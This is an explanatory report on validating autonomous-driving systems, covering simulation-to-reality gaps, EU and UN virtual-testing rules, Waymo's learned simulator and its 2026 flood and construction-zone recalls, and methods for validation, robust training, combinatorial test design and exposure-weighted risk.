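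The study recommends using the method to find suspicious cases, not to prove that a simulation is good enough. A large map distance can be a reason to reject a simulated result or examine it by hand, but a small one removes only one cause for concern about one model on one set of images. The study used single frames from one camera, so it doesn't cover changes over time, other sensors or the car's decisions. The check is quick, taking about a second per map on one graphics processor and about 50 minutes for the whole set.

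### From images to test verdicts

For safety, the most important question about a simulator is whether its test results hold in the real world, but researchers have studied this least. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found that 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, for example by making images more realistic or simulated traffic more lifelike. Only 24% aimed purely to measure the gap.

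The kinds of measurement they reported were:

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | 34 |
| Nothing reported | 23 |

A study can appear in more than one row, but only 61 combined several of the first four kinds. Safety outcomes include collisions, which 26 studies counted, and near misses. Only eight studies reported how often the system passed or failed, or how often someone had to take over. Fifteen studies proposed a way to reduce the gap but didn't substantively check that it worked.

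A simulator can improve on one measure and still give testers false confidence. If simulated rain looks more realistic but the tyres still grip too well, a car may stop in time in the simulator when it would hit the pedestrian on a real road.

The survey covers peer-reviewed papers published in English since 2018, so it leaves out most of what companies do privately. Its counts also show what researchers measured but not how well they measured it.

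### Repeating simulated tests with physical vehicles

The most direct check is to run the same test with a physical vehicle. In a survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues describe work by Fremont and others, who specified scenarios in simulation and then repeated matching ones with a real car. They measured collisions and the difference between the simulated and real paths. Stocco and others compared a small-scale physical vehicle with its virtual copy. According to the survey, such experiments have shown that simulated failures may only partly carry over to the physical vehicle, so some of them are false alarms.

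A small model car costs little to crash, so researchers can repeat far more failures with it than with a full-sized one. But its weight, brakes and sensors differ from those of a real car, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that physical tests on a scaled platform do not establish what a full-sized vehicle would do.

Of the 235 studies, 55 compared their results with a reference in which the scene, sensing and vehicle control were all real. Fifty of these included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware, and the other five used recordings. A recording is enough to check whether a detector finds the same pedestrian, but not to confirm the result of a closed-loop test.

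Researchers can test real sensors in a chamber that produces artificial rain, fog or spray. Only three of the 235 studies used one.

Testers who can't use a physical vehicle can at least repeat a test in a second simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. When two simulators give different verdicts on the same test, at least one must be wrong. Matching verdicts are weaker evidence that the simulators are right, because both may make the same simplification, such as treating a wet road as a dry one.

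### Virtual tests in European law

Regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer offers simulated results as evidence that a vehicle is safe. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a defined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking.

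Manufacturers must show that their system is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as more risk than a human-driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. Because they do so partly through their own documents and tests, the regulation's preamble calls for criteria to assess their results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains", the programs used for simulated testing. Besides judging whether the vehicle passed, the authority must carry out a *credibility assessment* to judge whether the simulation is good enough for its results to count as evidence.

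The regulation also requires attention to rare conditions. Its definition of a critical scenario includes heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras. These conditions are hard to arrange on a track, which gives manufacturers good reason to simulate them but also leaves few real results to check the simulation against.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for automated valet parking. The rules prepare for lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. In one test, the tester varies only the position of the smallest object that the car must detect. The tester places it in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp, and the car has to stop each time. The regulation made only two small changes to the existing annex on how authorities assess vehicles, and neither concerns simulation.

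### The new UN rules

The United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. They consist of a UN Regulation on the approval of vehicles and a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists the UN Regulation under the provisional number 185. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley from before the vote, explains that each participating country has to put the technical regulation into effect through its own rule-making. China, for example, is drafting mandatory national standards based on it, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

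Manufacturers will have to combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Their virtual testing tools must also meet strict credibility criteria, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). After a vehicle goes on sale, manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting its performance. This monitoring can reveal false confidence that the earlier tests missed, but only once the vehicle is on the road.

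Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM said in June that they would take effect in about a month, while an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The two dates may refer to different texts.

There is also no settled way for authorities to judge a simulator in practice. A guidance document for both texts was still a draft after a workshop in the spring. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) indicates that the drafters expected to submit a restructured version to a UN working group in September. The draft explains how to assess the credibility of simulations but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, adds no new obligations. Few studies have compared the verdicts of simulated and real tests, so authorities that want to set a limit on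 missed failures will find little published evidence for choosing one.

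## Waymo's generated driving scenes and its 2026 recalls

Companies publish little about how well their simulators predict what happens on the road. Waymo is a partial exception because it has shown what its newest simulator can produce and has had to report some of its cars' failures to regulators. In February 2026, it announced the Waymo World Model, a *learned simulator*, which is a model trained on recordings to generate sensor data in response to actions or instructions. Its published examples included a flooded street. In April, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Texas, and the company recalled its driverless fleet.

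### How the Waymo World Model works

CARLA builds its streets from objects that artists made by hand. Waymo started instead with Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned how scenes look and change by training on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further on driving so that it produces lidar data in the form Waymo's sensors record, along with matching camera images.

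The simulator can continue a scene from a real recording. One of Waymo's examples starts with a recorded encounter with a wrong-way vehicle, then switches to generated images. From that point the test is a closed loop, because the simulator generates what the sensors would detect wherever the driving system takes the car.

Engineers can control a scene by choosing the car's driving actions. They can also edit the scene's layout to add road users, set the traffic lights or alter the road, and use text to change the time of day or the weather, or to request an entirely new scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what all of a Waymo car's sensors would record. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real footage, but a dashcam usually faces forwards, so the model has to invent most of what lies beside and behind the car.

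Text gives less exact control than CARLA's settings. An engineer can ask for the same street in fog, but the word "foggy" does not specify how far a driver can see. Like other image generators, the model might also change something else, such as the shape of a distant car.

Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so the model's lidar scans of floods must be based on the scans Waymo provided, which may include few floods. Still water can reflect most of a laser pulse away from the sensor, so a scan of a flooded road may look very different from a scan of a dry one. Waymo did not report in its announcement how closely the generated scans match real ones.

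### Leaving the recorded path

The simplest way to reuse a recording is to replay it. Suppose the recorded driver passed an obstacle at a steady 40 miles an hour, but the system under test brakes hard, slowing by 6 metres per second every second. After two seconds, it should be 12 metres behind the recorded car, but the replay still shows the view from the recorded car's position. A following vehicle would also keep to its recorded path and might drive straight through the braking car.

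Three-dimensional reconstruction solves part of this problem. Software uses the recorded images, often with lidar, to build a model of the street that it can render from new positions. In one method, a *neural radiance field*, a neural network stores the colour and density of each point in space. Another, *3D Gaussian splatting*, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. If the car brakes, the software can render the view from 12 metres further back, because the recorded car's cameras captured the street from that spot.

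The method has more trouble if the car swerves into the next lane. The renderer may then need to show the far side of a parked van, which no camera recorded, and it may leave a hole or smear nearby colours across the gap. Small changes of position cause little trouble, but the errors grow as the car moves further from the recorded path.

According to Waymo, its learned simulator stays realistic and consistent on such new routes because it can generate the missing parts. Those parts may differ from what was really there. For example, the model might generate an empty pavement behind the van when the real one had a child on it. This matters little for testing whether the car can handle streets of this kind, but a great deal for establishing what would have happened on a particular drive. Waymo mentions that second use too, giving the example of whether its car could safely have gone ahead instead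 of yielding. The answer depends on how the other driver would have reacted, which the simulator can also only estimate.

Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations. Each generated moment depends on earlier ones, so errors can build up. The company has built a more efficient version of the model for longer scenes, such as a car negotiating a narrow lane with oncoming traffic.

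### Crash tests in reconstructed streets

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) used reconstruction for safety tests in *NeuroNCAP*. They rebuilt streets from nuScenes recordings and placed another road user on a collision course with the car. It was either stationary in the car's lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. The researchers then ran UniAD and VAD, the two camera-based systems that also did poorly on Bench2Drive, in a closed loop. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision:

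| System | Stationary | Head-on | From the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| VAD | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |

Poor rendering is unlikely to have caused the crashes into stationary obstacles. For comparison, the researchers ran a simple program that kept a constant speed and braked when UniAD or VAD detected an object ahead. It hit the stationary obstacle in fewer than 10% of runs. The two systems could therefore usually detect the obstacle in the reconstructed images, but their planners did not stop for it.

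The program crashed in every head-on and side test, where braking alone was not enough. A good driver might swerve in these tests, but swerving would take the car away from the recorded path and make the images less reliable. Reconstruction is therefore better suited to testing whether a system brakes than whether it can steer out of danger.

### The case for events the fleet has never met

Reconstructing a scene requires a recording of it. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own driving data has learned from limited experience, and that Genie 3's training on general videos lets engineers explore situations the fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a snow-covered tropical street and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water.

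Waymo's fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver when the company made this argument. Over that distance, an event that happens once in 100 million miles would occur about twice on average, with about a 14% chance that it would not occur at all. Two recordings are far too few for both training and testing, and waiting for more would expose passengers to the danger.

This is a good reason to generate such scenes, but their value as tests depends on their accuracy. Engineers have no fleet recordings of events the cars have never encountered, so they can't check the generated versions against them. They can check the simulator on ordinary rain and traffic, then hope it is equally accurate for a tornado. They could also stage some conditions, such as standing water, on a track and compare the sensor data with the simulator's output.

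The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Outsiders can judge from the published clips how realistic the scenes look, but not whether the driving system behaves in them as it would on a real road.

### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. Waymo described the event in its recall report to the US regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The company told the Los Angeles Times that it happened during severe weather in San Antonio (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026).

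The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, every Waymo vehicle then able to operate without a driver. Because of the defect, a car on a faster road might slow but not stop when it detected a lane that could be impassable. The report's field for the cause is blank.

Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain. On the day of the event, it changed its weather rules and maps to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This did not change how the cars responded to a flooded lane, and the company was still developing a final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

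Despite the new limits, another Waymo car drove into a flooded street, and the company paused its service in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* lists Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio as the other cities where Waymo paused service in May because its cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets.

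### Generating a flood and handling one

The public evidence doesn't show that the simulator failed. Waymo could generate a flooded street in February and its car drove into floodwater in April, but the company has not published which flood tests it ran, which version of the driving software it tested or how the car behaved in those tests. It may have run no tests like the San Antonio event. It may have run some and missed the problem because the simulation was inaccurate, or found the problem but not yet fixed it.

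According to the recall report, the car's system detected the water. It may have underestimated the depth (a perception error), or judged the depth correctly and made a bad decision (a planning error). More realistic pictures of water might help with a perception error but would do little for a planning error.

A flooded cul-de-sac is also a poor substitute for a flooded main road. With the same braking as before, a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 miles an hour and less than 4 metres from 15, excluding reaction time. A system could stop correctly in the cul-de-sac every time and still fail at higher speed, where the defect occurs, according to the recall report. A shallow-looking sheet of water over a dip in the road is also a much harder test than water with furniture floating in it, which is obviously too deep.

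For a test to be useful, the tester must also know how the car should respond. With water on the road, that depends on depth, since a car should drive through a puddle but stop before a flood. If an engineer requests "a flooded street" in a text prompt, the images may look convincing without showing a definite depth, so the tester cannot be sure whether the car should have stopped. Waymo may have a way to specify the depth, but its announcement does not describe one.

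Camera and lidar output can show a car approaching the water, but a separate vehicle model has to calculate whether the tyres lose grip or the current pushes the car sideways.

The recall shows that being able to generate a condition in simulation is not evidence that a driving system can handle it. Such evidence would have to include test results broken down by speed and water depth, and some check that real cars behave as the simulated ones do.

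### The construction-zone recall

Roadworks are far more common than tornadoes, yet they led to a larger recall in June, covering 3,871 vehicles. The amended report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 events. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes meant to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where work was under way.

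The report attributes this behaviour to the system failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. For Phoenix, it mentions only failed recognition. It doesn't divide the seven Bay Area events between the two explanations, so it is unclear how many came from perception and how many from planning.

This time the remedy included new software, which all the driverless vehicles had received by 29 June. The software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The company began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

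The problem came back after 1 October, with eleven cars entering closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of those incidents happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Such limits work only if the company knows where the closures are or the car can recognise one when it arrives.

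The events show that the June software didn't fully fix the problem, but their number alone can't show whether it helped. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo expanded its service area in California in August. If its cars drove more freeway miles as a result, the number of events could have risen even if the risk per mile fell. A fair test would compare the number of events per closure encountered before and after the update.

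The recalls also weaken the argument that rarity was the main obstacle, because Waymo's cars meet roadworks often enough to provide recordings, and its layout controls let engineers build custom road scenes. Waymo has not disclosed whether it tested the June software in simulated closures, or how closely any such tests matched the lanes its cars later entered.

### Waymo's response and the position in late November

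California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited three cars that entered an area closed for construction near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic in San Francisco. The department noted that these events happened after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo replied that the construction-zone events had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

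On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, described in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy. The other covers junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic. This second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 vehicles were recalled, the whole driverless fleet.

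A Waymo spokesperson called the recalls standard steps in testing and refining the technology as it expands to more complex settings, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company also says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. That could be true even if the cars handle closed lanes and flooded roads poorly, since those conditions make up a small part of all driving.

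Flooding was still disrupting the service on 18 November, when at least five Waymo cars became stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, according to the mayor, cited in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff needed half an hour to move it remotely. News reports do not establish whether the water disabled these cars or the software chose to stop. If the software stopped them in water they could have crossed, it made the opposite mistake from the one in San Antonio, and tests using only deep water would not reveal it.

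Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). At the end of the month, its cars were still off the freeways. California will keep its ban until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems, including with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

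## Building controlled variation into training and evaluation

Waymo's 2026 recalls followed failures on public roads. To find such failures earlier, a developer needs controlled variation in the training, validation and test data. The model learns to handle a condition from varied training data. The developer then uses varied validation data to choose the version that handles the condition best, and a separate varied test set to measure how well that version performs.

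Suppose a developer trains two versions of a pedestrian detector on images of streets with and without fog. In this invented example, version A finds 96% of pedestrians in clear air and 60% in fog, while version B finds 95% and 80%. If the validation set has no fog, the developer will choose A and lose much of the benefit of the foggy training images. If the test set has no fog either, the developer will report 96% and won't learn that A finds only 60% of pedestrians in fog. If only the training set lacks fog, validation and testing will reveal the weakness, but probably neither version will detect pedestrians well in fog.

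### How the choice of validation data changes the winner

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much the validation data matters. Its test program, DomainBed, compares nine training methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The program trains on all but one domain, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every domain. For each method, it tries 20 random choices of hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. The study trained 45,900 networks in total.

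They chose among the 20 resulting models in three ways:

- *Pooled validation* uses held-out images from the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains without one of the training domains, checks the model on that domain, and averages the results over all such domains.
- *Test-domain validation* uses images from the hidden domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a fair way to compare methods, but it shows what better validation data might achieve.

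The table gives the average accuracy on the hidden domains for five of the nine methods:

| Method | Pooled | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

CORAL ranks first with pooled validation, and MMD ranks first with the other two ways of choosing validation data. IRM rises from eighth of nine to second when the validation images come from the hidden domain. No method beats ordinary training by more than one point under any of the three, so a researcher could make any of several methods look best by choosing the validation data.

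Much of the change in scores comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the link between a digit's colour and the right answer changes from one domain to another. Without it, ordinary training would score 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%, and IRM would score lower than ordinary training even with test-domain validation. Colored MNIST is still a useful warning, because a driving dataset has the same kind of confounding when all its night images come from one city. Pooled validation images contain the same misleading link as the training images, so validating on them can't reveal that a model depends on it.

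Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than pooled validation for every method in DomainBed, even though it seems closer to real use because it checks each model on a domain it hasn't seen. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) also found no reliable benefit from a rule that favoured models with high and consistent scores on left-out domains. Zaveri designed the rule on two datasets, then tested it unchanged on two new ones with 14 test domains. It improved accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. All 14 of the rule's choices looked more robust in validation, but only five did better on the test domain. The study used one small network and short training runs, so it doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere.

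A developer can also alter the validation images. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, trained classifiers on one domain and validated them on images with 76 kinds of alteration. Across published methods and their own, scores on unaltered validation images had a weak negative correlation with accuracy on the unseen test domains. Choosing a method by its score on the altered images instead raised test accuracy by 22.2 points on one dataset and 7.3 on another. The gain was only about 1 point when they used the altered images to set the learning rate, which has less to do with robustness.

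These validation scores were too high when a method had trained on some of the same alterations. To prevent this, Efthymiadis and colleagues train on half of the groups of alterations and validate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the scores. After choosing the settings, they train the final model on all the alterations. A developer of driving systems could do the same, for example with fog and glare in one half and rain and darkness in the other.

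Labelled images of the target conditions are the best evidence for choosing between models. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that labelling a few such images for validation is feasible. In DomainBed, ordinary training did about 2 points better when models were chosen using test-domain validation rather than pooled validation. A developer who has 200 real images of foggy streets could therefore use some of them to choose between models, as long as the final test uses others. Many researchers still don't validate this way. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, follows DomainBed's pooled method.

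### Training on the worst setting

Validation can only select from the models that training produces. The simplest way to produce a more robust model is to add varied images to the training set in fixed proportions. Two other methods concentrate training on the cases where the model currently performs worst.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, start with a program G that changes one natural condition in an image. G takes a photograph x and a setting δ, such as an amount of snow, and returns the same scene with that much snow. For rotation or scaling, a programmer can write G directly. For weather, a generative model learns it from unlabelled images. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters w that make the average error on the original photographs small. The new method instead solves

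minimise over w: average over images of [ max over δ of error(G(x, δ), y; w) ],

where y is the correct label. If a photograph of a road sign gives errors of 0.2, 0.5, 1.4 and 0.9 at four amounts of snow, the method trains on the version with an error of 1.4. As the model improves on heavy snow, another setting may become the worst, and training moves on to that one.

Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points on parts of ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. They also combined two learned variations to handle two changes at once, and reused a variation learned on one dataset to train a model on another. The experiments only tested classification of single images, including road signs, so they provide little evidence about driving.

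The method also depends on G. If G draws snow so thick that the sign disappears, the error will be very high, and the method will select that image and train the model to detect a sign where none is visible. Limiting the range of δ reduces this risk. G also can't learn a condition that nobody has images of.

*Worst-group training* needs training images labeled by condition, but no image generator. The usual version, Group DRO, gives each group of images a weight and raises the weights of the groups with the largest errors. A common form of the update multiplies each weight by exp(η × error), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If clear days and rainy nights start with equal weights and have errors of 0.2 and 1.2, one update with η = 1 (usually much smaller in practice) gives clear days 27% of the weight and rainy nights 73%.

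Group DRO scored below ordinary training under all three kinds of validation in DomainBed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also reports 76.7% for Group DRO and 77.5% for ordinary training on VLCS, one of the same datasets. These comparisons measure accuracy on a domain that was absent from training, whereas Group DRO is designed to improve accuracy on the weakest group *within* the training data. It therefore better suits a developer who has rainy-night images on which the model does poorly than one who has no such images. Even then, a small group is easy to overfit, and its high error may come from bad labels, which are common in images of bad weather.

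### Retraining on altered images

Simple image alterations can also reveal weaknesses in driver-assistance systems. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of alteration from earlier research and kept 32, discarding those that made the scene unrecognisable or gave an impossible view, such as an upside-down road. They used these, at five strengths, to test SegFormer, a segmentation model, and DAVE-2, a network that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. DAVE-2 drove in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with a separately trained model for each.

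| Alteration | Segmentation (mean IoU) | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark dots over the image, was among the worst alterations for segmentation but barely affected driving. In Udacity, snow harmed driving much more than segmentation. Which alterations were dangerous also depended on the simulator. Each driving figure comes from 50 drives, on ten roads at five strengths, so chance can't explain a difference as large as 30% against 96%. The researchers suggest that the cars' different physics caused the difference, though the separate training of the two models may also have contributed.

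They then retrained both systems on altered images and tested them in simulated weather:

| Simulated weather | Segmentation before | Segmentation after | Roads completed before | Roads completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | not tested | not tested | 35% | 78% |

Retraining helped in every kind of weather, but the alterations may not account for all of the improvement. The retraining data also included a new street for SegFormer and two new roads for DAVE-2, and neither system was compared with a version retrained on the same scenes without alterations. Both systems improved in clear weather too. SegFormer's gains in fog and rain were three to five times its gain in clear weather, which suggests that the alterations helped in those conditions. Its gains under overcast skies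 and at sunset were about the same size as in clear weather.

The driving results are less precise because each test road accounts for about 7 percentage points. The paper describes 15 roads, but its percentages and failure counts fit 14. After retraining, the car failed on three roads in each of clear weather, rain and snow, perhaps because those roads were hard in any weather. It also drove less smoothly, with more than twice as much side-to-side movement in clear weather.

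The alterations used for retraining appear to have included artificial fog and snow, so these conditions were not entirely new in the test. All the tests took place in simulation, and the researchers caution that the gains may not carry over to real roads. Simple edits produced much smaller gains on real photographs in the Bosch study.

### Choosing which combinations to test

A test has to cover combinations of conditions as well as single ones. Take five factors with four levels each: time of day, rain, fog, traffic and road type. They make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The following 16 include every pair of levels exactly once, such as dense fog with jammed traffic or heavy rain on a motorway:

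| Test | Time | Rain | Fog | Traffic | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | none | none | empty | residential |
| 2 | day | light | light | busy | motorway |
| 3 | day | moderate | moderate | jammed | city |
| 4 | day | heavy | dense | light | rural |
| 5 | dusk | none | light | light | city |
| 6 | dusk | light | none | jammed | rural |
| 7 | dusk | moderate | dense | busy | residential |
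| 8 | dusk | heavy | moderate | empty | motorway |
| 9 | lit night | none | moderate | busy | rural |
| 10 | lit night | light | dense | empty | city |
| 11 | lit night | moderate | none | light | motorway |
| 12 | lit night | heavy | light | jammed | residential |
| 13 | unlit night | none | dense | jammed | motorway |
| 14 | unlit night | light | moderate | light | residential |
| 15 | unlit night | moderate | light | empty | rural |
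| 16 | unlit night | heavy | none | busy | city |

Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, so no smaller set could cover them all. Engineers call such a table a *covering array*. NIST, the American standards institute, defines it in slides (2016) as a table that includes each combination of the chosen size at least once. In an *orthogonal array*, each combination appears equally often, which isn't possible for every set of factors. This table is also orthogonal, so each level of fog appears once with each level of every other factor, and a tester can fairly compare the average result in dense fog with the average in clear air.

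A similar table of 64 tests covers every set of three levels. How likely each table is to include a failure depends on how many particular levels have to occur together to cause it:

| Levels needed for the failure | Included in 16 tests | Included in 64 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 25% | 100% |
| Four | 6% | 25% |
| Five | 2% | 6% |

The 16 tests include an unlit night with heavy rain, an unlit night with dense fog, and heavy rain with dense fog, but never all three together, so a car that fails only in that combination would pass every test. The 64 tests would include that combination, but would miss three-quarters of the failures that occur only when four particular levels are combined.

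In its manual, the software company JMP justifies small tables by noting that most failures in systems testing come from interactions among a few components. This may not hold for neural networks, which can respond to many small cues at once.

Covering a combination once may also not be enough. If a car fails in 20% of drives in a given combination, a single drive will miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten drives about 11% of the time. A failure in test 16 also doesn't show its cause, so the tester has to repeat the test with less rain, then with street lighting, and so on. The danger may also lie between two levels of fog, or at the far end of one. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) addresses part of this problem by covering pairs or triples of the important factors and adding tests at both ends of each numerical range.

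Some combinations are impossible. If one of the road types were a tunnel, for example, it couldn't be tested with heavy rain. Deleting a test that combined the two would also remove the other pairs that test covers, so the tester must list the impossible combinations first and build the table around them. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which only 34 of 36 combinations are valid.

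### Keeping some conditions out of training

If the model trains on all 1,024 combinations, the test can't show how it handles a new one. The developer can reserve different parts of the grid, depending on what the test should measure:

| Reserved for testing | Combinations | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| The 64 that cover every triple | 64 | New mixtures of familiar conditions |
| All dense fog on unlit nights | 64 | A pair of conditions never seen together |
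| All heavy rain | 256 | Rain heavier than any in training |

The first test is the easiest, because the model has seen very similar scenes. The third most resembles encountering an unusually violent storm. The validation set needs its own reserved combinations, or the developer will choose a model without knowing how it handles unfamiliar ones. The remaining training data should still show every class of object in every condition it includes, since learning to handle cars in fog may not help the model handle cyclists in fog.

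Reserving conditions for testing does not remove errors that the training and test scenes share. If a simulator's wet roads never reflect headlights, the model won't learn to ignore reflections, and the simulated test won't reveal the failure. Reserved towns and objects can show whether the model has memorised particular streets, but the reflections will be missing there too. The developer therefore needs real images for the most important slices and needs to repeat some simulated drives on a test track, though neither will cover more than a small part of the grid.

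### From slices to overall risk

A balanced test gives rare conditions far more weight than they have on the road. The tester should therefore report the failure rate for each slice separately, then weight the slices by *exposure*, the share of driving that takes place in each. The overall failure rate is the sum of each slice's failure rate multiplied by its exposure.

The next table compares two systems (the numbers are invented):

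| Condition | Share of driving | Failures, system A | Failures, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Clear night | 15% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Rain by day | 14% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Fog at night | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| All slices, equal weights | | 3.25% | 1.5% |
| All slices, weighted by exposure | | 0.32% | 0.55% |

B has the lower failure rate when all slices are weighted equally, and it does better in its worst slice than A does in its own, but A would fail less often on the road. More than a third of A's expected failures come from the 1% of driving that takes place in fog at night. If the operator kept A off the road in those conditions, its failure rate would drop to 0.20%. The operator would not have found that remedy from the overall failure rate alone.

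The result depends on the exposure figures. If fog at night made up 4% of driving, B would be slightly safer. Fleet logs and weather records can supply these figures, but the tester needs the share of driving for each combination of conditions. Multiplying the share of rain by the share of heavy traffic gives the wrong figure if rain causes traffic jams. An estimate of harm would also need to weight each failure by its severity.

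Exposure can also guide the choice of exact test values. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that first covers the combinations of broad levels, then draws specific values within each level, often according to how common they are in reality. Most "dense fog" tests would then use typical dense fog, and few would use the thickest.

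The worst slice looks bad partly by chance, as does the worst room in ObjectNet. If a system has a true failure rate of 5% in each of 64 slices, and the tester runs 100 drives per slice, the highest measured rate will average about 11%. To correct for this, the tester can rerun the worst few slices with new random seeds and report the second result.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

Testing even a modest number of model versions on the same test set can inflate the best score. Suppose 20 versions are all truly 90% accurate, and the developer tests each on the same 400 images. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and if the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92.8% on average. Real versions tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions.

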